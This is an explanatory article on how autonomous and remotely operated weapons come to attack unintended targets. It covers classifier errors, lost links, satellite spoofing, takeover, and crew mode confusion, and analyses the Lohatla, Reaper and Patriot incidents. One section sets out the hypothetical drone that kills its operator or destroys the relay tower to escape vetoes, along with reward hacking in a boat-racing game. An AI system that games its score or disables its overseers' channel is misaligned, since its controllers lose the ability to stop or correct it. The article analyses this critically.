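# Erratic attacks by military machines: how people misjudge who is in control

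## What it means for a weapon to be under control

Armies and navies use many machines that can attack with little human help, including air-defence systems, drones, uncrewed boats, and loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find a target. Occasionally one of these machines attacks someone its own side did not mean to attack. It may have broken down, lost radio contact, come under an enemy's influence, or followed its instructions in a way nobody foresaw. People who see the attack, including the machine's own crew, often think it was deliberate.

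Some of these machines are autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person once activated. Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, counts Israel's Harpy drone as arguably one, since it could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Drone use has grown since then. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most of these drones still depend on a person controlling them by radio.

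In a hypothetical case, six soldiers are walking back to base at dusk when a tracked robot with a machine gun opens fire on them from the edge of a wood. The robot has their own army's markings. The soldiers drop into a ditch, and the patrol leader radios headquarters to ask who gave the order.

Headquarters may struggle to reply because the patrol leader is asking four questions at once: whose machine it is, who can command it now, whether anyone ordered this attack, and who is accountable for the attack.

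A robot's markings help only to identify its owner. An army paints its emblem on a robot once, at a depot, and the enemy may since have captured that robot or painted one of its own robots to match.

Command in the present moment depends on the control link, the communication channel through which an operator monitors and commands the machine. An operator is a person who runs or supervises a weapon and can, at least in principle, intervene. When the control link fails or somebody cuts it, the machine is in a state called lost link, and nobody may be able to command it while that lasts. CSIS compares the link to a tether and notes that most of today's uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course without it. Others keep operating. In a takeover, an outsider gains the power to command the machine, so somebody does command it, but not anyone its owners chose.

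An order to use force must first pass through a line of people called the chain of command. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike mission with one small attack drone involves three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. The commander's decision has to reach the pilot before the pilot can carry it out over the control link. The chain of command and the radio can therefore fail separately. A commander might call off an attack when the link is already dead, or an operator might fire without orders over a perfect signal. The robot in the wood may have been on somebody's screen all evening, with a working link, without anyone ordering it to shoot.

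The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, states that every act of war must follow policy, so any use of autonomy must fall under a command regime that sets objectives, methods and limits. This describes how an army should organize command, but a robot can still fire on its own side even when all the regime's documents are in order.

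Responsibility for a weapon's actions does not follow automatically from control over it. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, American personnel remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI in weapons, but identifying which person is responsible can be difficult. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, so the drones search for them one at a time. If the swarm then breaks the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

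### Three degrees of supervision

Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by how far a person takes part in choosing the target. The best-known terms place the human in, on or out of a "loop", which is roughly the American strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (Leys 2018, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*). Human Rights Watch defined the three terms in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, and the US directive has a parallel set.

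| What the person does | "Loop" term | Term in the US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Selects each target | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Watches, and can veto an attack | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Takes no part after activation | Human out of the loop | Autonomous |

The columns match only roughly. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, compares the two vocabularies and notes that the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon system" also includes weapons whose actions a person can veto. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous class is also broader than its name suggests. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single vehicle. The class also includes missiles that find their target only after launch. For these missiles, the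 Department of Defense relies on procedure to make it likely that only the targets the operator picked are in the missile's field of view. A missile can therefore hit something other than the target a person chose, after that person has lost all control over it, and still belong to the most closely supervised of the three classes.

A human veto over a weapon works only if there is time to use it. Leys gives the example of the Phalanx, a last-ditch defence against missiles on US Navy ships. Crews can set it to engage incoming missiles automatically, because waiting for a sailor's approval could mean losing the ship. Leys argues that once the exchange is faster than human reactions, the supervisor is irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst. Human Rights Watch accordingly counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. DiNapoli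 (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants the "loop" scheme a certain appeal as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes.

### Control that shifts during a mission

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, raised a more basic objection in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It reviewed many official studies of "levels of autonomy" and judged them "counter-productive" because they focus on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together. The board also thought they wrongly suggest that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission.

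The board proposed treating autonomy as a division of tasks between person and computer. On this view, no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. A computer may steer the aircraft while a person studies the video and picks the target, so the same aircraft operates at two levels of autonomy at once. The division also changes during the mission. Software may plan the route and handle the take-off, a person may take over near the target, and software may bring the aircraft home. The board also saw a hazard in a machine whose assumptions keep it from detecting a change in the situation, because it may go on efficiently following a plan that no longer fits.

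The board's objection is persuasive as advice to people who design and buy machines, but it is less help to the patrol in the ditch. The board says that humans supervise every system "at some level", which is true in the sense that somebody wrote the software's limits. But setting a limit in software last year is not the same as supervising a burst of fire tonight. The three degrees also still describe well enough who is choosing the target at a given moment, though they don't work as permanent labels for a machine. Most of the schemes that the board disliked descend from Thomas Sheridan's early work for NASA, and by the board's own account, Sheridan wanted a vocabulary for the state of interaction at a given time.

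The shifting division makes it much harder for an observer to tell who or what is controlling a weapon. A bystander who sees a drone turn, dive and explode cannot tell from the airframe whether a person or a computer made the turn, because that depends on software and on settings at a distant console. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, but each drone could also correct its own path after losing the signal. Someone watching from the airfield could not have told whether an operator or the onboard computer was steering.

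Sometimes only a rule separates one degree of control from another. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The drone would look the same without that rule. Even experts with time to study the evidence disagree. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which attacked retreating forces without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

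The target can also be chosen outside the machine that fires. CSIS argues that software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once will soon select and attack targets without a person in the loop, and that governments should count this software as a weapon in its own right. Somebody who examined the wreck of one of these drones might find no trace of the decision to send it.

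Even people who work alongside the machines have trouble. In its 2016 study, the Defense Science Board listed low observability, predictability and directability among the barriers to trust, meaning that human teammates may be unable to see what a machine is doing, predict what it will do next, or step in when something goes wrong. The machine may also have different sensors from theirs, and so act on different information about the same surroundings.

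### Attacks that nobody intended

The US Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as any use of force that hits "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend" as targets of American operations. The definition includes damage to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, so an attack on the intended target can still qualify.

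That definition depends only on what some people intended, regardless of the machine's condition. If a robot in perfect working order fires on a patrol that its operators wanted to protect, that is an unintended engagement. A broken robot that fires into an empty hillside may hurt nobody and fall outside the definition. People who are fired on cannot apply the definition, because they see the damage but do not know what was intended.

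The 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive differ on whose intention counts. The original 2012 text, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, refers to what "human operators" did not intend. The 2023 text uses "commanders or operators", which adds people higher in the chain of command but gives no guidance for cases where commanders and operators intended different things. The directive may change again, since CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

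The directive treats unintended engagements as the result of failures, and it defines failure widely. A failure is any "actual or perceived" loss of the function that the designers intended, so a weapon that works while its crew believes otherwise can count as having failed. The causes on its list range over very different things:

- mistakes by people, and faulty interaction between people and machine
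- malfunctions, coding errors and poor communications
- enemy cyber-attacks, and tampering with parts before they reach the factory
- jamming, which drowns out a radio or satellite signal so that the machine cannot receive it, and spoofing, which feeds it a false signal that it accepts as real
- decoys and other enemy countermeasures
- battlefield situations that nobody anticipated

An enemy plays a part in only about half of these. The Pentagon's stated aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and it does not expect to eliminate them. It notes that only a weapon that never engaged anything would carry the lowest possible risk.

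### Who is watching, and what they must choose between

Three groups of people have to make sense of such an attack, and they start from different evidence. The crew (the operators and the commanders directly over them) can see the displays and know what they commanded the machine to do, though not always what it did in response. Friendly people nearby, such as the patrol, can see the machine and perhaps its markings, and can ask their own side for more information. The people under attack and their government have the damage, the wreckage and whatever the other side chooses to tell them. That government's task is attribution, which means establishing whose machine carried out the attack, who controlled it and whether they intended the attack.

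All three groups face the same five explanations.

- Somebody in the chain of command ordered this attack on these people, and the machine carried it out.
- Somebody ordered or permitted an attack, but the operator or the machine mistook the wrong people or objects for the target.
- The machine malfunctioned, and a fault in its hardware or software caused it to fire.
- The machine has lost its link and is still carrying out old orders, which its commanders would change or cancel if they could reach it.
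- An outsider has diverted the machine with false signals, or has taken it over and is giving the commands.

These can overlap. For example, enemy jamming may cut a robot's control link, and the robot, still following its old orders, may then mistake a patrol for the enemy.

Suppose headquarters checks and radios back that nobody ordered the attack. If headquarters really knows what every operator on its side did that evening, the patrol can rule out a deliberate attack by its own army. The patrol still cannot tell whether a cease-fire order would help. An operator who has mistaken the soldiers for the enemy can stop the attack as soon as headquarters reaches them, but if the robot has lost its link, it will not receive the operator's command to stop.

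## How a weapon's behaviour departs from its orders

Whether a cease-fire order can stop a machine depends on what has gone wrong with it. The possible causes range from a snapped metal pin to instructions the machine carried out exactly, and most leave it looking as if it is in working order. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), notes that a weapon can fail and still function, though "in a very altered way".

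### Malfunction

On the morning of 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. Their crews were about to fire live ammunition at ground targets up to two kilometres away. Lekota (2007), then minister of defence, gave parliament the official sequence of events in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. The gun at the right-hand end jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other crews kept firing, which was normal practice. When its gunners resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left, so that it pointed along the row, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. The burst killed nine soldiers and injured 15.

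The first newspaper reports were wilder. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "rogue gun" that turned through 360 degrees and sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer failed to shut it down because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. Even the more sober accounts differed on how many shots were fired and how quickly. At the firing rate that Hosken and colleagues give, 550 rounds a minute, 15 shots would take more than a second and a half. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the minister told parliament eight shells were fired in two seconds.

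There were three competing explanations. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence artillery in the mid-1990s, suspected the software. He told the technology news site ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon warned against fully automatic control of this model. South Africa automated the guns anyway, without Oerlikon's help because the country was under an arms embargo.

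Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reports that Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's thought a shell stuck in the breech might have gone off and ignited the ammunition in the canisters, which would have sent the turret spinning. He said the incident was "not a robot gone out of control".

Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the army's board of inquiry blamed a snapped connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that switches between hand and motor drive. The investigators found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. They also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. A police investigation also cleared the software.

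The board's explanation has the best support. Ten other guns had the same kind of damage, and the fault only had to turn the gun, since the crew was already firing it. The crews had also set their guns to manual that day, which counts against the software theory. But in manual mode the crew clamps the barrel in position after aiming, and the published summaries of the inquiry don't explain how a clamped barrel swung through a right angle. Young continued to blame negligence. He said the evidence suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power if it tries. Missing end-stops are compatible with a broken connection, because they would explain why nothing stopped the swing once it began. Outsiders could not easily check any of this. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* shows an opposition party still demanding the full report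 under a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, who had confirmed that it was finished.

At Lohatla, soldiers at the neighbouring gun would have seen a crewed weapon 20 metres away turn towards them and fire. They had no time to work out why. Malfunctions often leave clues, though, such as a jam, a jerk or a burst of fire at nothing. They can also happen without any autonomy, and in this case no computer selected anyone as a target.

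### Target-recognition error

Software that recognizes targets is usually a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. Its developers show it thousands of labelled pictures and adjust it until its answers match the labels. This doesn't ensure that the program relies on the vehicle in the picture. If every tank in the training pictures stands on grass and every truck on sand, the program can label every picture correctly by distinguishing grass from sand.

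Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how much a network can rely on the ground around a vehicle to identify it. The study used pictures from synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground in any weather. On a standard collection of ten military vehicles, a modern network named the vehicle correctly 99 percent of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and trained the network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It was still correct 73 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

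That shortcut fails when the ground changes. Shaya trained the network on 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and it scored 96.8 percent on new pictures from those settings. In factory, urban and woodland scenes it scored 22.8 percent. Blanking out everything except the vehicle raised the score to 30.8 percent, so the unfamiliar background had been misleading the network. Accuracy also fell when the viewing angle changed. It averaged 57 percent when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest one in training, and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

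In another of Shaya's experiments, most vehicle types had training pictures from the test angle, but a few did not. With a 45-degree gap, the network identified those few correctly only 9 percent of the time, and mostly mistook them for types it had seen from that angle. An army's picture library will always have gaps like this, so a weapon may mistake an ambulance that nobody photographed from above for whichever listed vehicle it most resembles.

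These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because many of Shaya's errors would be harmless in war. Confusing two makes of lorry is less dangerous than confusing a lorry with a missile launcher. But accuracy is similarly uneven in tests with military vehicles. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organization TNO ran a general-purpose image model on vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It scored 81, 88 and 45 percent on the three videos, depending on video quality.

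*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) defines brittleness as a rapid decline in a model's performance outside its training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would expect to be irrelevant. The paper gives the example of a model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. If developers keep adjusting the model to do well in those tests, its performance in the tropics may get worse without anyone noticing.

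A classifier's confidence score is a poor safeguard. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for finding missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, it performed well under perfect conditions and badly after a subtle change. It was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, Air Force Times reports. The newspaper also cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, for Maven, the main American system for sorting surveillance data and proposing targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

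For example, a loitering weapon's camera might pick up a bus at the edge of a wood. If the classifier gives "rocket launcher" a score of 90 percent and the weapon's settings permit an attack at 80, the weapon hits the bus squarely. Its flight shows no sign of a mistake, because its aim is good and only the label is wrong. Older systems make such errors too. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how an American Patriot battery classified a British jet as a missile in 2003.

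A weapon can also hit the wrong target because people supplied the wrong information. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the military had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. If so, the missile followed its orders, but parents outside the school could not have told whether it had.

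### Lost link

After a lost link, a machine's old orders cause trouble if the situation has changed since, or if newer instructions never arrived.

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* traces such a case almost minute by minute, the crash of an MQ-9 Reaper in the Middle East region on 6 May 2017. The Reaper is a large drone used for surveillance and strikes. A distant crew flies it by satellite during its mission, and a second crew near the runway handles take-off and landing. If the aircraft stops receiving commands, it flies a stored emergency route.

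1. At 20:03 the distant crew handed the Reaper over to the landing crew.
2. A minute later the landing pilot sent the aircraft a new emergency route and announced that it had gone. The aircraft never received it, so the distant crew's old route stayed in its memory.
3. The pilot switched off the aircraft's satellite modem, as landing crews commonly did. From then on the distant crew could not take the aircraft back.
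4. At 20:25 another Reaper, transmitting at high power on the ground, drowned out the signal that showed the landing crew what their aircraft was doing.
5. Within about a minute the crew cut their own command signal. This was the standard procedure, and it should have sent the aircraft along their emergency route.
6. The Reaper climbed, turned away from the airfield and set off along the old route, which led far back into the mission area. The first points on that route also kept its transmitters switched off. It ran out of fuel and crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the crew had lost sight of it.

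The manufacturer reviewed the data and found no malfunction in the aircraft. The pilot recalled seeing a message that the emergency route was transmitting, and the recording confirms that the message appeared. But it only showed that the ground station was sending the route. To anyone below, the Reaper would have looked like an aircraft on a mission, climbing and holding its course.

In September 2009, controllers lost contact with an armed Reaper over Afghanistan. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a crewed aircraft brought it down because it was on course to leave Afghan airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds that it was heading for Tajikistan and that a fighter's missile destroyed its engine. The controller regained contact at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside. Border guards in Tajikistan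 would have seen an armed American aircraft flying steadily towards them, though nobody was directing it.

A machine's owners may not know that it is still in the air. A US Army surveillance drone lost its link soon after launch from Arizona in 2017. According to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*, the army searched nearby, found nothing and concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated, but it had flown 630 miles.

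None of these aircraft attacked anyone. The danger is greater with an autonomous weapon, which needs no further command to attack. Suppose a commander orders one to hit an ammunition depot at 18:00. The link fails at 17:15, and the two sides agree on a ceasefire at 17:30. The weapon hits the depot on time. It has followed its orders, but the commander would have cancelled them if the link had still worked. The other side sees an accurate attack half an hour into the ceasefire.

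### Jamming and spoofing

Most long-range drones find their way by satellite. Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver on the drone measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A delay of 0.07 seconds means the satellite is 21,000 kilometres away. Three such distances would fix the drone's position if its clock were perfect. But a clock error of one millionth of a second shifts every distance by 300 metres, so the receiver uses a fourth satellite and solves four equations for its three coordinates and its clock error.

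Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to drown out. When a jammer transmits noise on the same frequency, the receiver can no longer calculate a position. The drone's software detects this at once and may fall back on its compass, airspeed and motion sensors, whose errors build up over time. A bystander might see the drone wander, circle or come down in a field, though it may also fly on in roughly the right direction for a while. Jamming can also block the control link, so the drone loses contact with its operator too.

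Spoofing is harder to notice because the receiver still calculates a position, but the wrong one. The autopilot operates "as if it is heading towards the intended destination" while the drone goes somewhere else, according to *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace. What Can be Done?*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media.

An example with invented numbers shows how a small error can grow without setting off an alarm. A drone is flying due east through still air at 50 metres per second. Once a second, its software predicts the drone's position from the last position it accepted, and rejects any satellite position more than 50 metres from that prediction.

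At first the false signal matches the drone's true position, so the reported position doesn't jump. Then the signal starts to place the drone too far south, and the error grows by five metres every second. The autopilot steers north to return to its route. The software's map shows the drone staying on that route, but the real drone is moving north at five metres per second.

| Time since the false signal began to drift | Real distance from the route | Distance from the route according to the software |
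|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 m | About 0 |
| 1 minute | 300 m | About 0 |
| 10 minutes | 3 km | About 0 |
| 1 hour | 18 km | About 0 |
| 2 hours | 36 km | About 0 |

The software's position check never triggers because each prediction starts from a position that already includes all the earlier error. After two hours the drone is 36 kilometres off course, but the positions compared at each check have differed by only about five metres, a tenth of the limit.

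The one remaining clue is that the drone has to point its nose about six degrees to the left of its route to move north at that rate, while the software calculates that it is travelling due east. The usual reason for such a mismatch is a crosswind, so the software calculates that a wind of five metres per second is blowing from the north. Because that is an ordinary breeze, the software corrects for it and reports no fault.

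Steering a drone off course with a false satellite signal is difficult. The signal has to match the drone's position closely at the start and then overpower the real satellite signals along about 360 kilometres of flight. If the false signal stops, the drone's measured position suddenly jumps by many kilometres, which the software would catch. Very accurate motion sensors, or a camera that compares the ground with a stored map, would also expose the drift.

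If nothing exposes the spoofing, the drone reaches what its software calculates to be the target and dives on a place 36 kilometres to the north, possibly in another country. People there would see a straight approach and a controlled dive. They also could not tell spoofing from a badly programmed route. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) lists both Russian action and route-setting errors as possible causes of the stray flights over the Baltic region.

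### Takeover

A spoofer can push a drone off course but cannot give it orders, which an outsider can do in a takeover. Broadly, the outsider might do this by imitating the owner's control station, tampering with the machine's software in advance or misusing an insider's access.

A machine may be working perfectly when an outsider takes control of it. The outsider picks a target, the machine attacks it, and the real operators find that their commands no longer work. In a subtler case, their displays might still show a normal mission. Bystanders correctly see the attack as deliberate, but they are likely to blame the owner by mistake, because the owner's markings are on the wreckage.

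### Instructions followed in an unforeseen way

Even a quite simple weapon can also do exactly what its instructions say and still attack somebody its commanders wanted to protect. Suppose an army tells a loitering weapon to attack any radar of a certain enemy type inside a certain rectangle. An allied unit then captures one of these radars, drives it into the rectangle and switches it on. The weapon identifies the radar correctly and destroys it. The machine worked properly, but the people who wrote its instructions had not thought of captured radars.

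Software that learns by trial and error can also cause a weapon to depart from its orders. Its designers give it a score to maximize, and it may raise that score in a way they didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also learn a goal that leads to the intended behaviour in training but not in other situations, which they call goal misgeneralization. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists both among the dangers of autonomous weapons and warns that even rigorous testing may not reveal how a system will behave in the field.

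The best-known example is a story that US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton told at a conference in 2023. A drone earns points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator can forbid an attack. The operator's refusals keep the drone from earning points, so it kills the operator. The trainers then penalize it for killing the operator, so it destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's commands instead.

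News outlets and social media spread this as the result of a real simulation, which it was not. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who called it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" and said the service had run no such tests.

The logic is easier to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose a drone earns ten points for each missile site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids three of the attacks. An obedient drone scores 70, while one that silences the operator can attack all ten sites and score 100. A penalty of 1,000 points for killing the operator makes obedience the better choice again, until the software finds that destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders also leads to 100 points and carries no penalty. The designers have ruled out one way of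 silencing the operator, but the drone still scores more by doing so.

The story depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real weapon. The drone must be able to attack its own side's people and equipment, and its software must have learned in training that doing so raises its score. Most importantly, the scoring must treat the operator's silence as permission. If the drone scores only for attacks that the operator has actively approved, destroying the tower leaves it unable to score. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that a badly chosen score can reward disobedience, but it provides little evidence of how likely a real drone is to attack its operator.

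A real but less dramatic case comes from outside the military. In 2016 OpenAI described software it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the software circled in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

A weapon that follows its instructions in an unforeseen way looks competent from the ground, because it flies well, picks out a target and hits it. If the target is its own side's communications tower, observers may well suspect a traitor or an enemy takeover before they consider the weapon's scoring rules.

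### What a bystander can see

These causes can also combine. In the 2017 Reaper crash, accidental interference from a friendly aircraft cut the control link, and the Reaper then followed outdated instructions. A bystander sees only the last stage. Jerky or wandering movement is a fairly good sign of a malfunction or jamming, but steady movement followed by an accurate strike fits every other cause and a deliberate attack equally well.

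| Cause | Movement before the attack | What the machine hits | Could it pass for a deliberate attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: somebody ordered this attack | Steady | The chosen target | It is one |
| Malfunction | Often sudden or jerky | Whatever is in the way | Sometimes, especially at close range |
| Target-recognition error | Steady | The wrong people or objects, often accurately | Yes |
| Lost link | Steady | The original target, after the order has lapsed, or nothing | Yes |
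| Jamming | Wandering, or steady for a while | Usually nothing, or a random place | Sometimes |
| Spoofing | Steady | A place some distance from the real target | Yes |
| Takeover | Steady | A target that the outsider chose | Yes, and it is one, but not by the owner |
| Instructions followed in an unforeseen way | Steady | Something that fits the instructions but not their purpose | Yes |

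## How a weapon's own crew misreads it

A crew has much better evidence than a bystander, but it can still misjudge what its weapon is doing or will do next. A screen shows only part of how the machine is working, and the operators infer the rest from training and experience.

### What a crew has to go on

The best-documented example is the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the radar tracks objects in the air, software assigns each one to a category based on features such as its flight profile and point of origin, and the system's two operators see a symbol for that category on the screen. The symbol doesn't show why the software chose the category, so the operators cannot tell from the symbol alone whether an object fits it well or barely.

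Operators under pressure find it hard to use a recommendation that comes without reasons. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an invented case in which software recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, who cannot make sense of the recommendation in time. The controller may follow it blindly or start to ignore the software altogether. Patriot crews had a similar choice, and the US Army had trained them to follow the software.

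The army trusted the system partly because of its reputation. According to official figures from the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scud missiles that Iraq launched at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those it launched at Israel. Bode and Watts note that a congressional report later put the overall figure below 9 percent. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot and other army air-defence systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the apparent success made the army complacent. After 1991, he writes, the army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

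Watching an automated system is also dull. Automation often gives crews less to do but more indicators to watch. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air-defence centre, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect this of anyone. People struggle to concentrate on a screen when nothing unusual happens for hours. When something happens, they first have to work out what is going on, and they may be out of practice at responding.

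### Mode confusion

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode a machine is in, and so about what it will do next.

A crew's confusion about who controls a military machine can kill people even when no weapon is involved. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes how the American destroyer John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's navigation system to backup mode, which let crew members at different stations take over the steering. They then lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The captain had got used to backup mode partly because some automatic functions were hard to understand,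 but the mode also removed built-in safeguards.

Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system called Safeguard, which the United States built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that mode reasonable for Safeguard, since almost anything at that height during a nuclear war would be a target. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. The army first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in 1991, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to manage each step of the defence.

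### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, apparently coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe signal, an automatic radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry into the incident.

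The software had misclassified the jet because its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a jet descending towards its base met them. The criteria covered the many such missiles available around the world, but the inquiry thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq.

The missing reply was also one of the criteria the software used to choose the symbol. The crew could easily have taken the silence as confirmation of the symbol, although it was not independent evidence.

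The inquiry's best explanation for the silence was a power failure in the Tornado's identification equipment. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen had probably misread their own machine as well. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that the system fired by itself.

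The ministry's summary does not specify Patriot's mode, but it describes the crew deciding to fire. Bode and Watts report that the decision fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, only partly explains the shootdown, although many writers cite it. This crew had very little other evidence. Waiting might have prevented the shootdown. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that believes a missile is a minute away also has a strong reason not to wait.

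### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired at anything. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding adds that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when several stood close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready.

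The director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so only the standby setting kept them from firing. The first launcher to become available fired at once. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. The new precaution had made the mistake easier, because an order that sounded like preparation now caused the batteries to fire.

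As the Patriot missile neared the supposed target, it switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile there, but a US Navy F/A-18 was nearby, and the Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

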